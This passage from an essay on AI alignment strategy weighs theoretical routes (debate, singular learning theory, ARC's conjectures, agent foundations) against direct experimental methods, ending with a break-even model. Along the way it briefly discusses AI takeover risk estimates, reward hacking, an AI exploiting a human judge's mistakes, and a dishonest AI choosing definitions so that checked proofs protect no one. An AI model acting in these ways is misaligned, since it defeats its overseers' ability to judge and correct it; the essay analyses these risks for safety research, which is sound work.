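Debate does best on these tests, mainly because of its theorems, but the comparison with mathematics makes it look stronger than it is. Wiles could remove the condition in Ribet's theorem by proving that semistable curves are modular. The conditions in the debate theorems include facts about human judgement, which cannot be proved mathematically, so the theorems may be correct and still not apply.

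Singular learning theory has the best early results, and Laudan's rule would favour it because its experiments have grown so quickly. Its weakness is that a direct method, switching off formatting features inside the network, reduces the same bias almost as well and needs fewer resources. A result that an indirect route contributes to the target's field is stronger evidence for that route if people working directly on the target could not have obtained it with as few resources.

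By that standard, ARC's large gains over sampling are impressive but do not count as early results, because the networks were random and untrained. ARC does best on public milestones. It has said which failures would make it reconsider, and it has reported that one of its own conjectures was refuted. This gives ARC and its funders a better chance of noticing if the approach is failing, though it does not make success more likely.

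Agent foundations does worst. MIRI gave up its agent foundations team, but no failed prediction forced it to. The agenda has no connecting theorem and no early results. Modularity had neither for Fermat's Last Theorem in 1975, so a route with such a record can succeed, but many forgotten theories must have had the same record, and nobody has counted them. Testing natural latents on trained networks would be the clearest way to improve the agenda's record.

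## Should alignment research take indirect routes now?

A route can do well on all five tests and still take too long. Mathematicians could wait centuries for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem because the delay did no harm. Alignment researchers may have only a few years before AI systems become more capable than people. Whether they should take indirect routes now depends on how much time is left and on whether a theorem about AI would apply to the systems that companies build.

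### What direct methods may miss

Tests of present systems may reveal little about systems more capable than people. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate and a founder of Resolution, gave this as a reason to work on theory. Companies have so far trained their models on tasks where people can recognise good work, and they have no data from tasks where people cannot.

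In Irving's example from the board game Go, a program that trains against an opponent of fixed strength learns to exploit that opponent's weaknesses, and then loses badly to a strong player. An AI system could exploit a human judge's mistakes in the same way once it is better than the judge at the task. Irving also recalls that Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot, had mostly learned to answer factual questions without saying anything racist, but readily wrote racist poems when the team taught it to write poetry. He accepts that more capable models may generalise better, but he thinks companies rely on this too much.

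Researchers can use theory to study AI systems that nobody has built. They can describe an AI with abilities that people lack, then ask whether a method of supervision would still work on it. According to Irving, none of the methods companies now use has been proven to work on such an AI, even in a simplified setting. He does not expect theory to supply a complete solution, but it might show that one training method fails in a theoretical model and a similar one succeeds, which would help companies decide which to develop.

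The obfuscated arguments problem is the kind of obstacle he has in mind, but experiments with human debaters revealed it, and the mathematical description came later. Theory was still useful because a mathematical model can include debates of any length. Present AI models lose accuracy after a few turns of debate, so tests on them reveal little about an obstacle that affects long arguments. This example supports combining theory with experiments more than it supports theory alone.

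### How few people work on theory

Nate Soares of MIRI made a related argument in 2022, in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. Soares expects AI to reach a point where its abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its alignment does not, which he calls the "sharp left turn". He reviewed more than a dozen research plans and judged that at least nine assumed this problem away or tried to avoid it. One of the nine was an earlier ARC project on getting an AI to report what it knows.

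Soares was more favorable to John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, from which natural latents developed. He doubted its key hypothesis but thought the work would solve a large part of the problem if it succeeded. In the comments on the post, Wentworth said he wanted claims about an AI's concepts that he could test on many existing systems, along with theorems to extend those claims to new kinds of system, which testing alone cannot do.

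Soares also praised Vanessa Kosoy and Scott Garrabrant for studying poorly understood aspects of thinking, and estimated that three to six people were doing such work. He wanted more such agendas, whether or not he believed in any one of them. If two hundred people had been working on a hundred largely unrelated attempts, he would have thought the odds might be favourable.

Theory has since become less neglected. Resolution announced at its launch that it planned to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. It has now received its $160 million grant and begun hiring theorists at well above normal academic pay. Most of this money supports singular learning theory, debate and related work. Agent foundations is still small, so the argument from neglect is stronger there. But neglect is a reason to work on a problem only if the work has a reasonable chance of success.

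### How little time there may be

Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports on the lectures Paul Christiano gave in Toronto in November. Christiano began by saying that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He means that AI systems would pursue goals of their own and have so much power that no individual could stop them. He puts the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, and hopes that governments will lower it by slowing development.

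In an interview the following week (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano sees about a one in three chance that AI becomes much better than people at almost everything (superintelligence) within a year if nobody slows down. He thinks the risk of a takeover in that year is closer to 10% than to 1%. Irving's most likely date for superintelligence is two to three years away.

These are personal judgements, but Christiano has not always predicted imminent disaster. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as having long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe.

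The mathematical routes were far too slow for such a deadline. Getting from Taniyama's problem to a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 39 years, and proving all the Weil conjectures took 25. Even the eight years between Ribet's theorem and Wiles's proof would be too long. Soares, who wanted more theory, expected work like Kosoy's and Garrabrant's to take about a century at the previous decade's pace. MIRI later gave up its agent foundations team partly for this reason.

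But if a takeover within three years is about as likely as not, work that takes longer could still matter. Christiano still runs ARC. He told Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He expects better graders and fixes for *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted, to help with the next few generations of models. After that, the hope is that AI systems will find a solution themselves.

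### Learning from current models

Other researchers think experiments are also the best way to develop theory. Soares's post quotes Stuart Armstrong, who studies how an AI in a new situation should extend what people have taught it. After many years of work on this, Armstrong concluded that philosophy, mathematics and modelling could take it no further, at least for now. Practical experiments seemed necessary to him, and he expected them to produce theoretical insights.

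One of his experiments used pictures of faces with words written on them. In the labelled pictures the expression always matched the word, so an image classifier could label them all correctly from the word alone. The algorithm then received unlabelled pictures, such as a smiling face with "SAD" written on it. It had to detect that either the expression or the word could explain the labels, and it could then query a person about which was right.

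Soares thought this was worth doing but had little to do with controlling a system after a sharp left turn. His colleague Rob Bensinger compared the two problems to building a safe bridge and a safe elevator. They disagree with Armstrong about whether advanced systems will fail in similar ways to simpler ones. If they will, experiments on current models are an easy way to practice for later. If not, good results could create false confidence.

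AI agents can also speed up direct work. In August 2026 Anthropic described a study of whether agents could retrain models to correct deception, flattery and similar faults. The researchers chose this task partly because public benchmarks already measure many such faults, so the agents could track their progress. They said other problems are harder to supervise, including the oversight of systems more capable than people. Automation may therefore help direct research least on these harder problems, where theorists most doubt direct methods.

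### Alignment has no fixed statement

Fermat's claim meant the same thing in 1994 as in 1637, and anyone could tell whether a proof ended with the right statement. *Math for AI safety* describes a simple case where this is not so. The mathematician Levine (2026) imagines developers building a tool to prove inequalities. They have to define what it should do, measure success, train it, test it and release it. The tool then correctly proves a weaker inequality than its user wanted, because the developers' definition did not capture the user's intention.

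Good behaviour is much harder to define for a general AI system. Levine's other example is a content recommender meant to benefit its users. If its developers measure time spent on the platform instead of defining "benefit", content that makes people angry or addicted can score well.

Christiano and Wentworth argued about this in the comments on Soares's post. Christiano thought researchers should work on the hardest concrete difficulties they can find, and he found the sharp left turn too vague to guide research. Wentworth objected that making the problem concrete might itself be the hard part. Christiano replied that "concrete" did not have to mean "formal", and that examples of a difficulty were enough if they showed why particular methods fail. Wentworth largely accepted this. ARC can therefore make progress without a formal definition of alignment.

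### From a model of AI to the AI

Even a precise theorem may not apply to the systems that companies use. Levine gives an example from game theory. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose the players are computer programs that can read each other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it.

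Löb's theorem, a result in logic, explains why two FairBots don't get stuck even though each depends on a proof about the other. The theorem states that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", then it can prove S.

1. Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If S had a proof, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, so S would be true.
3. The formal system can carry out the reasoning in step 2, so by Löb's theorem it can prove S.
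4. The FairBots find this proof, and both cooperate.

No opponent can defect while FairBot cooperates, provided that the formal system proves only true statements about the programs. Other researchers have checked cooperation of this kind in Lean. This FairBot can search through proofs of any length. A version with a limit on proof length also cooperates with a copy of itself if the limit is high enough, and Levine lists finding an explicit limit as an open problem.

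The theorem shows that such programs can cooperate with each other. It does not predict what two language models will do, because they do not choose their actions by searching for formal proofs. Checking the proof in Lean confirms only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, not that a real system satisfies them. Wiles did not have this problem, because Ribet's theorem was about Fermat's equation itself and not a simplified version of it.

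AI systems also change, so a result about one way of training networks may stop applying when companies adopt another. General theorems should last longer, but they are usually harder to connect to any particular system. Resolution proposes proving its guarantees under assumptions about training, rather than for neural networks, and then bringing real training as close to those assumptions as possible. It calls its future proofs "toy" and says experiments will probably be needed to check whether they are useful.

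### What AI mathematicians change

AI has made proofs much faster to produce. Alpöge and Claude produced their proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about six weeks. Irving thinks theory may be easier to automate than experimental work because a computer can check a proof, which gives an AI system a clear signal of success.

The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 settled 372 open problems. Fortnow points out that this was under a tenth of the problems the AI was given, but that is still a remarkably high share for open research problems. The figure is probably already out of date, since proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and of VP ≠ VNP followed within seven weeks.

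It still matters whether a route needs particular theorems. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of proving each one, independently. A route that needs five specific theorems has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting them all. If any one of 50 theorems would be enough, the chance is over 99%. Alignment researchers who want to benefit from AI should therefore prefer flexible targets, like the one that helped Ryan Williams with circuits.

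Someone also has to choose the problem. The Riemann proof began when Alpöge chose a toy problem over finite fields as the model, and Claude contributed many of the later steps. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis describes a theorem from his own work in group theory whose proof took only a few pages once he had conceived of the theorem and set up the right preliminaries.

*Theoretical alignment's second chance*, a forecast from December 2024, applied this idea to alignment. It argued that once AI could write excellent Lean proofs, the bottleneck would be skill at posing questions rather than solving them. The forecast gave theorists two or three months to prepare, which was much too short, but its main prediction now looks reasonable. Resolution similarly suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and says that AI models do not yet have the judgement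 of the best human researchers.

AI can already produce many questions. In the online discussion *Mathematicians are feeling the doom*, Levine reports that Claude and GPT generated more than 100 pages of open problems while he was writing his survey. He has published them for mathematicians to work on. It is harder to know which of them would help with alignment if solved.

Other participants doubted that alignment is mainly mathematical. One called it more of a philosophical and conceptual problem. Another thought many of the open problems were either ill-defined or too hard. An example is how to reason about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. Ordinary logic gives no useful answer, because everything follows from a contradiction. Someone has to decide what properties such reasoning should have before anyone can prove a theorem about it, and Lean cannot check whether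 they chose well.

This also limits how far people can trust AI with the work. Lean can check a dishonest AI's proof of a theorem that people have stated, but if the AI also chooses the definitions, it could prove something true that does not protect anyone. Resolution argues that automated research may not work in time even if the AI systems are not scheming, because honest errors of judgement are also hard to catch.

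Aaronson thinks it could take years to understand the recent AI proofs in mathematics, but people may not need to understand every proof. For safety, engineers could rely on a theorem with a checked proof if they understood the theorem's statement and could confirm its assumptions. They would still lose some of the benefit, because understanding why a proof works often shows which assumptions can be relaxed.

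### A break-even calculation

A simple model shows how these considerations combine:

value = chance of finishing in time × chance that the result transfers to real AI × benefit if it does.

All the inputs here are illustrative. Suppose a direct agenda is certain to finish in time and has a 50% chance of working on systems more capable than people. If success is worth 1 unit, the agenda's expected value is 0.5. An indirect route has two stages, stating the right problem and then proving the theorem. Each stage takes 15 years on average, with the same chance of finishing each year no matter how long the work has already taken. If the route finishes, the result has a 20% chance of transferring.

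With D years available, the chance of completing both stages is

1 − (1 + D/15)e^(−D/15).

For three years this is about 1.8%. To match the direct agenda, the indirect route would need a benefit of 0.5 ÷ (0.0175 × 0.2), or about 143 units. If AI makes only the proofs ten times faster, the chance of finishing becomes

1 − (10e^(−D/15) − e^(−D/1.5))/9.

If AI speeds up both stages, the 15 in the first formula becomes 1.5. The table gives the break-even benefit in each case, with the chance of finishing in brackets.

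| Tenfold speed-up | 3 years | 10 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 143 (1.8%) | 17 (14%) | 4.2 (59%) |
| Proofs only | 24 (11%) | 5.8 (43%) | 2.9 (85%) |
| Both stages | 4.2 (59%) | 2.5 (99%) | 2.5 (over 99.9%) |

An indirect route cannot remove more than all of the risk, so if a successful direct agenda would remove a tenth of the total, an indirect route is worth at most 10 units. On these inputs, an indirect route with a three-year deadline is worthwhile only if AI speeds up both stages. With ten years, faster proofs are enough, and with 30 years, the route could be worthwhile without any help from AI.

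Stating the problem is the bottleneck in the three-year case. A route that starts from an already stated problem can skip this first stage, and with faster proofs it has an 86% chance of finishing in three years. Its break-even benefit falls from 24 to 2.9. This favours precise problems, such as ARC's conjectures and the open questions about debate protocols, over agendas that still lack the right concepts.

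Proving a result faster does not help if the result does not transfer. If the chance of transfer is 5% instead of 20%, every figure in the table is four times as large. Even an immediate proof would then need a benefit of 10 units, the maximum possible here. Researchers can improve this chance by testing a theorem's assumptions on trained networks, which is partly experimental work.

The model treats each agenda as a single bet and leaves out partial results. It also compares whole agendas, while a researcher choosing where to work needs to know how much one more person would add. Irving argues that many safety researchers at AI companies would do more good in governments or non-profits, because so many people already work at the companies. By the same reasoning, a few more people can add more to a theoretical agenda than to the direct one, even if the direct agenda is worth more as a whole.

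Nobody knows the deadline, either. If AI speeds up only the proofs, someone who thinks deadlines of three, ten and 30 years are equally likely would get a break-even benefit of 5.4. This is close to the ten-year figure of 5.8, because the longer deadlines contribute most of the chance of finishing. Governments and companies could also change the deadline. Irving wants AI development to slow down now, and Christiano hopes that governments will intervene. If AI speeds up only the proofs, extending the deadline from three years to ten would cut the break-even benefit from 24 to 5.8.
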